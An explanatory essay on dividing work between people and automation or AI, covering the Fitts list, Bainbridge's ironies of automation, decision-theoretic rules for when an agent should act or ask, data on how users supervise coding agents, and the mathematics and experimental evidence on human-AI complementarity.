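The left column is outdated. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list but acknowledge that computers had by then overtaken people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognizing faces and reading lips. Machine learning had also given computers a form of inductive reasoning. Today's AI systems can also improvise and recall relevant facts, so a designer can't safely reserve any of these functions for people without testing current machines. If a machine surpassed people in all eleven respects, a designer who followed the list literally would assign people no tasks.

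In 1962 Fitts himself argued that anyone who understood exactly how a person performs a function could describe it mathematically and build a machine to do the same. On that view, if no machine can perform a function, it is only because psychologists don't understand it yet. He called his earlier attempt to list what people and machines each do better "trivial and somewhat misleading". Machines that learn from examples have further weakened the human side of that list, because engineers can now automate a skill that nobody understands.

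De Winter and Dodou reply that the list is best treated as a scientific theory. It is simple, covers many kinds of work, and correctly predicts that engineers will automate a function when machines do it better. They add that critics who prefer to discuss cooperation between people and machines seldom say whether to automate a particular function. Designers who have to make that decision may find the complaint fair. But correctly predicting what engineers will automate doesn't show that they should automate it.

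A deeper objection is that automating one part of a job changes the rest of it. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" treat a machine as a substitute for a person at one step, when in fact people respond to automation by changing their skills and routines. They think designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

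The 1951 report contains a good example, although it involves a display board rather than an automatic machine. American control centers had installed new flight-tracking boards, and their placement meant that the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Assistants had been learning the controller's job by watching, so the authorities now might have to open special schools. An engineer comparing the old and new boards only as displays would have missed this effect on training.

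Automation can also change how much people think ahead. In one simulator study, pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they didn't have to fly it. In another study, people let a computer assign most of the work when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy, so a computer added to help with heavy workloads would have been used least during them.

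### Bainbridge's ironies

Both of those experiments appear in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who was mainly interested in the operators of industrial plants. She observed that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", the same leftovers Licklider had noticed in 1960. Typically, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

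Taking over requires skills that the operator has stopped practicing. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of watching, an expert may perform like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

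Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. Managers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator is poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

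Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators see so few real failures. The problem is much smaller where frequent alarms give operators daily practice. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, and written procedures can't cover every case. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a similar point about specialists who treat variation in how people work as a fault, although few of their solutions would work without it.

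Her other remedies have drawbacks. A plant can shut itself down when something fails, but an aircraft in flight can't. An operator can follow a computer's decisions if it makes them at a human pace and by familiar methods, but restricting the computer this way may lose some of the efficiency that justified buying it. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault may hide it until nobody can correct it.

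Fitts and his colleagues had anticipated much of this. They warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their manual flying skill, a kind of loss that researchers have since measured in several professions. They also doubted that a controller who hadn't been following the traffic just before an emergency could take over sensibly. The list became famous without these warnings, and as de Winter and Dodou point out, later critics rarely credited Fitts and his colleagues for them.

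### Shneiderman and Maes on direct manipulation and agents

In the plants Bainbridge described, employers chose the automation that operators worked with. By the 1990s, ordinary computer users faced a similar choice about their own software. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates about whether people should operate programs themselves or delegate to programs that act for them.

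Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In this approach, the user points at visible objects, each action is quick and reversible, and the screen responds within a tenth of a second. He showed a display of about 4,700 young offenders, with age on one axis and the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan on the other. The rules allowed 25 days, but the display showed that many cases had taken longer. Some odd lines looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed groups of people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice at a glance.

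Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defended software agents, meaning programs that learn a user's preferences, keep running while the user does something else, and take the initiative. One of her group's agents sold secondhand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and wait until near the end of a two-month period before cutting the price. She argued that people had to delegate because the Web was too large and changeable to display, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of. She also said that people don't want to do some tasks themselves, and that she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

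Maes accepted that someone who never repairs a car won't learn how, but she saw no harm in this as long as a mechanic is available. She also accepted that delegating means giving up control over details. Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He thought talk of intelligent agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. He also worried that users couldn't predict what an agent would do. At one of the debates, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all came out blurred. The colleague hadn't known that the camera focused on whatever was in the center of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers.

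By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than its title suggests. Maes said that agents needed a good conventional interface, and that users had to understand them and be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted automatic adjustment beneath the interface, as when a car engine regulates itself while the pedal does what the driver expects. Maes thought they had mostly been studying different problems, since his users were professionals with well-organized data and hers were untrained people on the Web. She had deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes do little harm, so her examples were weak evidence about delegating dangerous ones.

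Neither described a trial in which people did the same task both ways, though Shneiderman called for such tests. He was too pessimistic about language, which he considered a failed way of controlling computers. Many people now delegate work by typing or speaking ordinary sentences. His concern about predictability has held up better, since users often can't tell in advance what a request will produce.

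### When to act, wait or ask

Two years after the debate, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative design, either the person or the machine may start an action, ask a question or take over a step. The difficulty is deciding when the machine should take the initiative. Horvitz used decision theory for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and illustrated the method with a program called LookOut.

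LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its value to the user. Suppose that acting when the user wants it is worth 1, failing to act when the user wants it 0.4, acting when the user doesn't want it 0, and rightly staying still 0.9. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

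- Acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- Staying still: 0.4 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 0.6, so the program should act only above that threshold. One can also calculate the threshold from the loss each mistake causes. The loss from an unwanted action is 0.9, the difference between rightly doing nothing and wrongly acting. The loss from a missed opportunity is 0.6, the difference between rightly acting and failing to act. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

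Asking adds two more outcomes, because a question may reach a user who wants the action or one who doesn't. Suppose it is worth 0.8 in both cases, since it causes a small delay in one and a small annoyance in the other. The expected utilities are then:

| Probability that the user wants the action | Act | Stay still | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | **0.85** | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
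| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| 0.9 | **0.90** | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Asking is best between 0.2 and 0.8. If the user is busy and a question is worth 0.65, the range shrinks to 0.5–0.65. If a question is worth less than 0.6, the program should never ask, because acting or doing nothing is always at least as good.

The threshold also depends on the situation. Horvitz noted that it rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted action is worse then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed opportunity is worse. Users of LookOut could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. The program could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

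The rule depends on accurate numbers. If a program overestimates the probability that its user wants an action, it will act too often even with the right threshold. LookOut's users could easily correct a wrong appointment, but some actions can't be undone. Suppose that wrongly deleting a set of files has a value of 0, failing to delete them when the user wants it has a value of 0.99, and both correct outcomes have a value of 1. The threshold then rises to about 0.99. The rule also treats the user's wishes as the only uncertainty. A program may correctly identify what someone wants and still do it badly, so researchers have since developed statistical rules for when a machine should leave a decision to a person.

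### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Fitts and his colleagues described four possible systems for air traffic control, from most to least automated: fully automatic control, automatic control with human monitors, a semi-automatic system in which people performed certain critical functions, and human control with better equipment. On a scale like this, every increase in automation reduces the person's role.

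Shneiderman later argued that the scale is a mistake. In work that led to his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he put the amount of automation on one axis and human control on the other. A piano has little automation and gives the player a lot of control. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver no control, which is right because no driver could react in time. A modern digital camera is high on both, since it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer frames, previews and adjusts the picture and decides when to shoot. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for that combination in most cases. He had already said in 1997 that he favored more automation if it preserved users' sense of control and their responsibility.

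The camera shows that a machine can be highly automated and still leave a person with a high degree of control. The blurred photographs from 1997 suggest that this requires the machine to make clear what it is doing. The camera had taken over the focusing without showing what it was focusing on, so the photographer could press the shutter but had little control over the result. A photographer can still look at each picture, because a camera takes them one at a time. It is harder to say what high control means when a machine takes hundreds of steps between human decisions.

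### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it asks the user for approval before doing either, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In Horvitz's terms, it asks almost regardless of how likely the user is to want the action or how much harm a mistake would do.

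Users approve nearly everything. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93 percent, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) gives 97 percent for single commands. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because if 97 percent of commands are sound, they should approve 97 percent. Testing their attention would require knowing how many of the bad commands they catch. But Anthropic reports "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop looking closely. These users resemble Bainbridge's operators, who could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. Anthropic also found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is plenty of time to form the habit.

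As people gain experience with an agent, many approve fewer of its actions individually and interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without individual approvals about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40 percent. jc-aiwiki, summarizing Anthropic's data, puts the interruption rate at 5 percent for people with about ten sessions and around 9 percent for experienced users. Both rates can rise together because someone who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt. Experienced users seem to rely on being able to step in rather than on controlling each step.

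People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, and they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start, so it would be hasty to conclude that experience teaches people to supervise well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also notes that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the default setting because they prefer to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the agent stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. That fits a mixed-initiative design, but a count of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

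These data are also of little use for judging agents that work for hours. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, short enough for a user to still remember the request. In January 2026, only about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though that cutoff had risen from under 25 minutes the previous October. Anthropic concluded that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. Agents have become more capable since then, so long stretches are probably more common now. Someone who returns to an agent after several hours is like Bainbridge's operator, who has to take over without having followed the process.

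For work of that length, approving each command looks like high control but gives people little. They may have more influence if they can review the agent's plan before it starts, follow a summary as it works, and undo what it has done. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* reports that users approved single commands almost automatically but rejected whole plans more often. This suggests that people exercise more judgment when they have a meaningful choice, though they may also reject plans because plans are more often wrong. Programming suits this kind of supervision unusually well because programmers can test the results and restore an earlier version, whereas sending emails or transferring money is harder to undo.

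Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high control is therefore plausible for software agents, but these figures can't confirm it. They come from one company's records of its own product, and they cover approvals and interruptions, not whether the finished work was better. Researchers could learn more by planting harmful commands in an agent's work and comparing how many of them people catch under different designs. They should do this in an experiment rather than in someone's daily work, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if its designers make it fail on purpose.

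## What complementarity means and when it is possible

Someone who checks an AI's work can correct its mistakes but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Simple arithmetic shows how good the checking must be to help.

### Two definitions and a running example

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests teams both for human-AI synergy and for a gain over the human alone. If *H*, *A* and *T* are the average scores of the human, the AI and the team on the same cases, synergy requires *T* > max(*H*, *A*), while a gain over the human alone requires only *T* > *H*.

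Suppose an architect and an AI each judge whether 100 building designs meet the fire code. Every answer is yes or no.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Architect wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The architect scores 80 alone and the AI scores 90 alone. An architect who adopts all of the AI's answers also scores 90. The architect gains ten points, but there is no synergy because the AI would have scored 90 anyway. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many experiments found a gain mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In such cases, it's unclear why a person should be involved unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

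The weaker standard is still useful where such reasons exist. If the law requires an architect to sign off on each design, a firm will want to know whether the AI helps its architects, even if the AI alone would do better.

The two agree on 80 designs and disagree on 20. Someone who always picked the right side of a disagreement would score 95. No method that chooses between the two answers can score higher, because both give the same wrong answer on the other five designs.

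### When overriding the AI helps

Now let the architect see the AI's answer and decide, wherever the two disagree, whether to override it. Let *c* be the share of overrides among the 5 designs where only the architect is right, and *w* the share among the 15 where only the AI is right. Each correct override adds a point to the AI's 90 and each wrong one subtracts a point:

*T* = 90 + 5*c* − 15*w*

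The team beats the AI only if 5*c* is greater than 15*w*, so the architect's override rate must be more than three times as high where the AI is wrong as where it is right. Overriding on 4 of the 5 and 3 of the 15 gives 91, which is synergy. Overriding on 3 cases in each group gives 90, the same as the AI alone. An architect who can't tell the cases apart and overrides half the time in both groups scores 85, which is better than the architect alone but worse than the AI alone.

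One can also measure the two override rates over all of the AI's wrong and right answers, including those where the person would have agreed with it. The required ratio is then the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is nine in this example. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 percent of trials, so the required ratio was three. Participants overrode 39 percent of its wrong answers and 28 percent of its right ones, a ratio of 1.4, so they were right in at most 64 percent of trials.

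A stronger AI makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose the architect and the AI are both right on 79 designs, only the AI on 18, only the architect on 1, and neither on 2. The architect still scores 80 alone, but the AI now scores 97, and the formula becomes *T* = 97 + *c* − 18*w*. The required ratio is 18, and the architect can add at most one design, which a single wrong override would cancel. The architect gains up to 17 points by following the AI, so a better AI can increase the gain over the human alone while leaving almost no room for synergy.

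### Different errors and telling them apart

How much synergy is possible also depends on whether the architect and the AI make mistakes on the same designs. In the next table, their scores stay at 80 and 90, and only the number of designs that both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the architect right | Ceiling | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
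| 2 | 18 | 8 | 98 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 95 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 92 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 | None is enough |

If the architect's and the AI's mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 2 designs. In the running example both are wrong on 5, on the assumption that they tend to find the same designs hard.

Different errors raise the ceiling and lower the required ratio, but they don't produce synergy by themselves. An architect who overrides in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores 85 in every row. To benefit from the different errors, someone or something has to judge which answer to trust.

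### Weighting answers by confidence

One clue is how confident each partner is. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model that combines a person's answer and confidence with a machine's. It assumes each partner gives every possible answer a score, which is usually higher for the right answer but contains random error. The model uses cases with known answers to estimate how reliable each partner's scores are and how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. It then chooses the most probable answer given both sets of scores.

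For yes-or-no questions, and if the scores are equally noisy, their formula for the pair's accuracy reduces to Φ(*d*), where

*d*² = (*x*² + *y*² − 2*ρxy*) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *d*. The person's accuracy alone is Φ(*x*), the AI's is Φ(*y*), and *ρ* is the correlation between their scores. For the architect and the first AI, *x* is 0.84 and *y* is 1.28. The pair would get about 94 designs right if *ρ* were 0, and 91 if it were 0.4. If *ρ* were 0.66, the pair would get 90, which is no better than the AI alone.

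Five shared mistakes in 100 correspond to a *ρ* of about 0.48. Perfect selection would then raise the score from 90 to 95, but under this model even the best use of confidence raises it by only about half a point. A high ceiling may therefore be a poor indicator of what a real method can achieve.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and several image-recognition networks sorted into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The correlation between a person and a network was around 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. On the most distorted images, human-machine pairs were right 63.6 percent of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8 percent when it also used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical errors.

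Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in another sense, for a human-machine pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. They found it only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Their networks also learned from labeled photographs, so the low correlation may not carry over to language models, which learn from human writing. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models by measuring a model's uncertainty by how improbable a text is under that model.

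Confidence helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence separates the two more reliably. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, analyze a rule that follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than the person has. For a person who is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of case, their formula gives a team score of about 90 with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time but whose confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The score rises to about 92.5 with an AI that is right only 85 percent of the time but whose confidence separates them much better. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 64 percent of the time for the first AI and 92 percent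 of the time for the second.

Complementarity isn't guaranteed even when both partners are calibrated, meaning that they are right in 70 percent of the cases where they claim to be 70 percent sure, and so on. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate partner alone, unless the rule practically always follows the same partner. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whoever is more confident.

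An architect may be right in 95 percent of the cases where they feel 95 percent sure, yet wrong in most of those where the AI disagrees. This can't happen when a calibrated partner is completely certain, because no further evidence can change the answer. One partner can therefore safely decide while the other corrects only mistakes it is certain of. Any broader guarantee requires either independent errors or records of how the two perform on the same cases. The model of Steyvers and colleagues uses such records, so the theorem doesn't rule out its success.

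### Learning when to defer to a person

So far the architect has decided when to override. A designer can also train the AI to decide which cases to answer and which to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. Let *s* be 1 if the AI passes on a case and 0 if it answers. Training then tries to minimize the sum over all cases of

(1 − *s*) × the AI's loss + *s* × the person's loss

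where the loss measures how bad an answer is. An older method, rejection learning, has a fixed penalty in place of the person's loss, so the AI passes on whatever it finds hard. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the ideal rule when every mistake is equally bad. The AI should pass on a case if, given what it can see, the person is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer. To apply this to the running example, suppose that 20 of the designs convert old buildings to new uses:

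| | Designs | AI right | Architect right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 80 | 77 | 63 |
| Conversions | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The AI should judge the new buildings and leave the conversions to its partner. Together they get 77 + 17 = 94 right, one short of the ceiling. This only requires knowing which partner is better at which kind of design, not spotting individual mistakes.

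The rule can also account for the cost of the person's time. On a conversion, the architect is 20 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right (85 percent against 65), so the AI should pass the question to the architect only if consulting them costs less than a fifth of what a mistake would cost.

Mozannar and Sontag also explain why the AI should learn when to defer while it is learning to judge. A simple AI may be unable to learn both kinds of design well. If the architect will handle conversions anyway, training can concentrate on new buildings, even though this makes the AI worse on its own. It is difficult to find a practical training formula that leads to the ideal rule, and Mozannar and Sontag were the first to find one for problems with more than two possible answers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how later researchers found that several such formulas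 can miss a perfect solution even when the AI can represent it. Those researchers have since improved the formulas and extended them to several experts.

Learning to defer requires records of people's past decisions on cases with known answers. These records can go out of date if the system changes how people work. An architect who sees only conversions may lose skill with new buildings, as Bainbridge's operators lost theirs, and would then be less help if the AI began to fail on new buildings.

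### Limits on combining two judgments

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that some combinations can never achieve synergy. They divided cases into types and assumed that the team's average loss on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. The team then behaves as if it gave the person's judgment a weight between 0 and 1, which may differ by type.

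In the example, let *n* be the architect's weight on new buildings and *k* the weight on conversions. The AI makes 3 mistakes on new buildings and the architect 17. On conversions the AI makes 7 and the architect 3. The team therefore makes

10 + 14*n* − 4*k*

mistakes, which is fewer than the AI's 10 only if *k* is more than 3.5 times *n*. The impossibility results are easy to see in this form:

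- If the team gives the person the same weight on every type, it can't beat the better partner. Here, equal weights give 10 + 10*n* mistakes, which is never below 10.
- If one partner is at least as good as the other on every type, there is no type on which the other can help.
- If each partner's error rate is the same on every type, the types give no clue about whom to trust.

For any number of types, synergy requires the person's weight to be high where the AI does unusually badly compared with the person. When the AI is better on average, synergy occurs exactly when the gap between the partners' average losses, multiplied by the person's average weight, is smaller than the covariance between that weight and the AI's relative weakness. If the AI passes all conversions to the person and nothing else, the product is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the covariance is 0.06. The difference of 0.04 is the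 four mistakes the team avoids in 100 designs.

Donahue and colleagues show why uneven performance matters with an example in which a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. On average the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the team gives the doctor a weight of 0.25 on the first type and 0.75 on the second. If the doctor's errors on the two types are 1 and 0.5, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the team is off by 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctor's errors are instead 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, the averages and weights stay the same, but the team is off by 0.45, less than either partner alone.

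Under the same assumptions, a team with synergy can't improve on the person's unaided results for every type. In the second case, the average error rises from 0.35 to 0.46 for the patients whose cases the doctor judged well. If the types correspond to groups of people, this raises a fairness problem, and a hospital may reasonably prefer a smaller average improvement that helps everyone.

### Shared evidence and unknown accuracy

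The methods so far all settle on one of the two judgments or something in between. By pooling their evidence, two partners can sometimes reach a right answer that neither would have given alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a person, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent, so neither would start treatment alone. If both flag the same person and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83 percent.

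Often, however, the doctor and the AI use much of the same evidence, and a doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation counts that evidence twice. In the framework's model, the result depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and on each partner's precision, which is higher when their errors vary less. Assume that the person's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand, and that the person always counts shared evidence twice:

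| Overlap | AI precision, relative to the person's, that produces synergy |
|---|---|
| One quarter | Up to about 2.6 times |
| Two thirds | Between about 0.7 and 1.1 times |
| Over three quarters | None |

An AI above the upper limits does better alone. When the overlap is two thirds, a person does worse with an AI below the lower limit than with no AI. A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse by seeing the AI's answer, and would always add something unless the AI already had all of that person's evidence. So in this model people don't necessarily become useless as AI improves, but their mistakes in using it can eventually outweigh what they know.

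*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) extends the analysis to choosing between categories and finds that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. In its data, people behaved almost identically with two language models. The stronger model, GPT-4o, did better alone than with a person, while the team using Llama-3.1-8b was on the border of synergy. In a simulation, trusting each model according to its reliability recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with GPT-4o but almost nothing with Llama.

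People also rarely know exactly how accurate an AI is on a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when someone can still be sure of benefiting from its advice. They compared the result only with the person working alone, which is the weaker standard. If the AI's answers have at least a known minimum connection to the truth, and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's, a cautious way of using its advice guarantees a gain. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person.

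Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. People may still gain from these models, but they can't count on it without some evidence of how accurate the models are.

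### What the model leaves out

A table of right and wrong answers treats each case as a single step. In a longer task, small improvements add up. An AI that gets each of ten steps right 97 percent of the time completes all ten correctly only 74 percent of the time. A person who caught half of its mistakes at each step, without adding any, would raise this to 86 percent. But wrong overrides also add up, and an AI that checks its own earlier steps would leave the person fewer mistakes to catch.

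The table also depends on what each partner knows. An architect may be right where the AI is wrong because the client mentioned a planned change that isn't in the drawings. Telling the AI about the change might raise its score to the ceiling and leave the architect nothing to override, though the architect would still have supplied the missing information. If privacy rules prevent the architect from sharing it, the AI has to decide when to defer without knowing what the architect knows.

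Creative work often has no single right answer. Judges can still rate designs made by a person, by an AI and by both together, so the definition of synergy applies, but the ceiling doesn't. The person may supply an idea and the AI the details, producing something that neither would have made alone. The definition doesn't apply if either partner can't attempt the task alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis.

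Even on factual questions, a team can reach an answer that neither partner first proposed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams of people and AIs answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly. The people alone got slightly over a third right, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have gotten about three quarters right. Some of the teams' advantage over that second figure may come from questions that only a person could answer. But people also used material from the AIs to revise their own answers, which can't happen when a team only chooses between finished answers.

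*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that one can establish synergy only after the fact, and that the usual definition doesn't say how long it should last. One update could turn the first AI in the running example into the second. If the architect kept overriding it at the same rates (4 of every 5 designs where only the architect was right and 3 of every 15 where only the AI was right), the architect would go from getting one more design right than the AI alone to getting about three fewer.

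Finally, *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) evaluates a team on more than accuracy, adding the effort of resolving disagreements with the AI to the loss from wrong decisions. If the architect needs five minutes per design, checking all 100 takes more than eight hours and corrects at most five mistakes by the first AI. Judging only the 20 conversions takes an hour and forty minutes and gets four more designs right. With the stronger AI, eight hours of checking can correct at most one mistake, which may still be worthwhile if that mistake would have left a building without a fire escape.

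## What experiments on human-AI teams have found

In experiments, people working with an AI do better on average than people without one, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Results vary widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems tested are now out of date.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. They searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, then followed the citations of the papers they accepted. A paper had to report how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, with enough statistics to compare them. Out of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They described 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several designs or measured several outcomes.

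Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g* to put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative figure for synergy means the team did worse than the better partner alone. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

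| | Comparisons | Synergy | Gain over the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

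The overall loss and the overall gain are compatible because the AI performed better than the human in two-thirds of the comparisons. In those cases, people who took some of the AI's advice scored higher than they would have alone, but still lower than the AI.

In deciding tasks, people chose among fixed options or gave a number, while in creating tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) overstates the evidence in reporting that teams often beat both partners at creative tasks, because there were only 34 such comparisons and the interval for synergy includes zero. The difference between creating and deciding tasks is better established. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person who creates something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most deciding tasks the person and the AI each made the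 whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues ran the same experiment on several kinds of material, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. They identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, so to reach 90 percent, people must have answered at least 17 of those 27 correctly.

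Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits both results, but the experiment didn't test it. People and the AI may also have misidentified different birds, which would have left people more of the AI's mistakes they could correct.

### How far the averages apply

Differences between the experiments account for about 98 percent of the variation in the synergy results, and chance accounts for the rest. The estimated spread implies that about 95 percent of true effects would lie between −2.4 and 1.9, which includes both very large losses and very large gains. Synergy was fairly common even though the average was negative. The team beat both partners in 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks. An earlier review by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, cited by Li and Steyvers, had found synergy in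 16 of 53 studies.

The reviewers' objections appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The first version of the paper covered only 25 studies and included the researchers' own experiments, in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3. Reviewers doubted that so few studies and a single task could support general conclusions. The researchers dropped their own experiments and widened the search to cover three and a half years.

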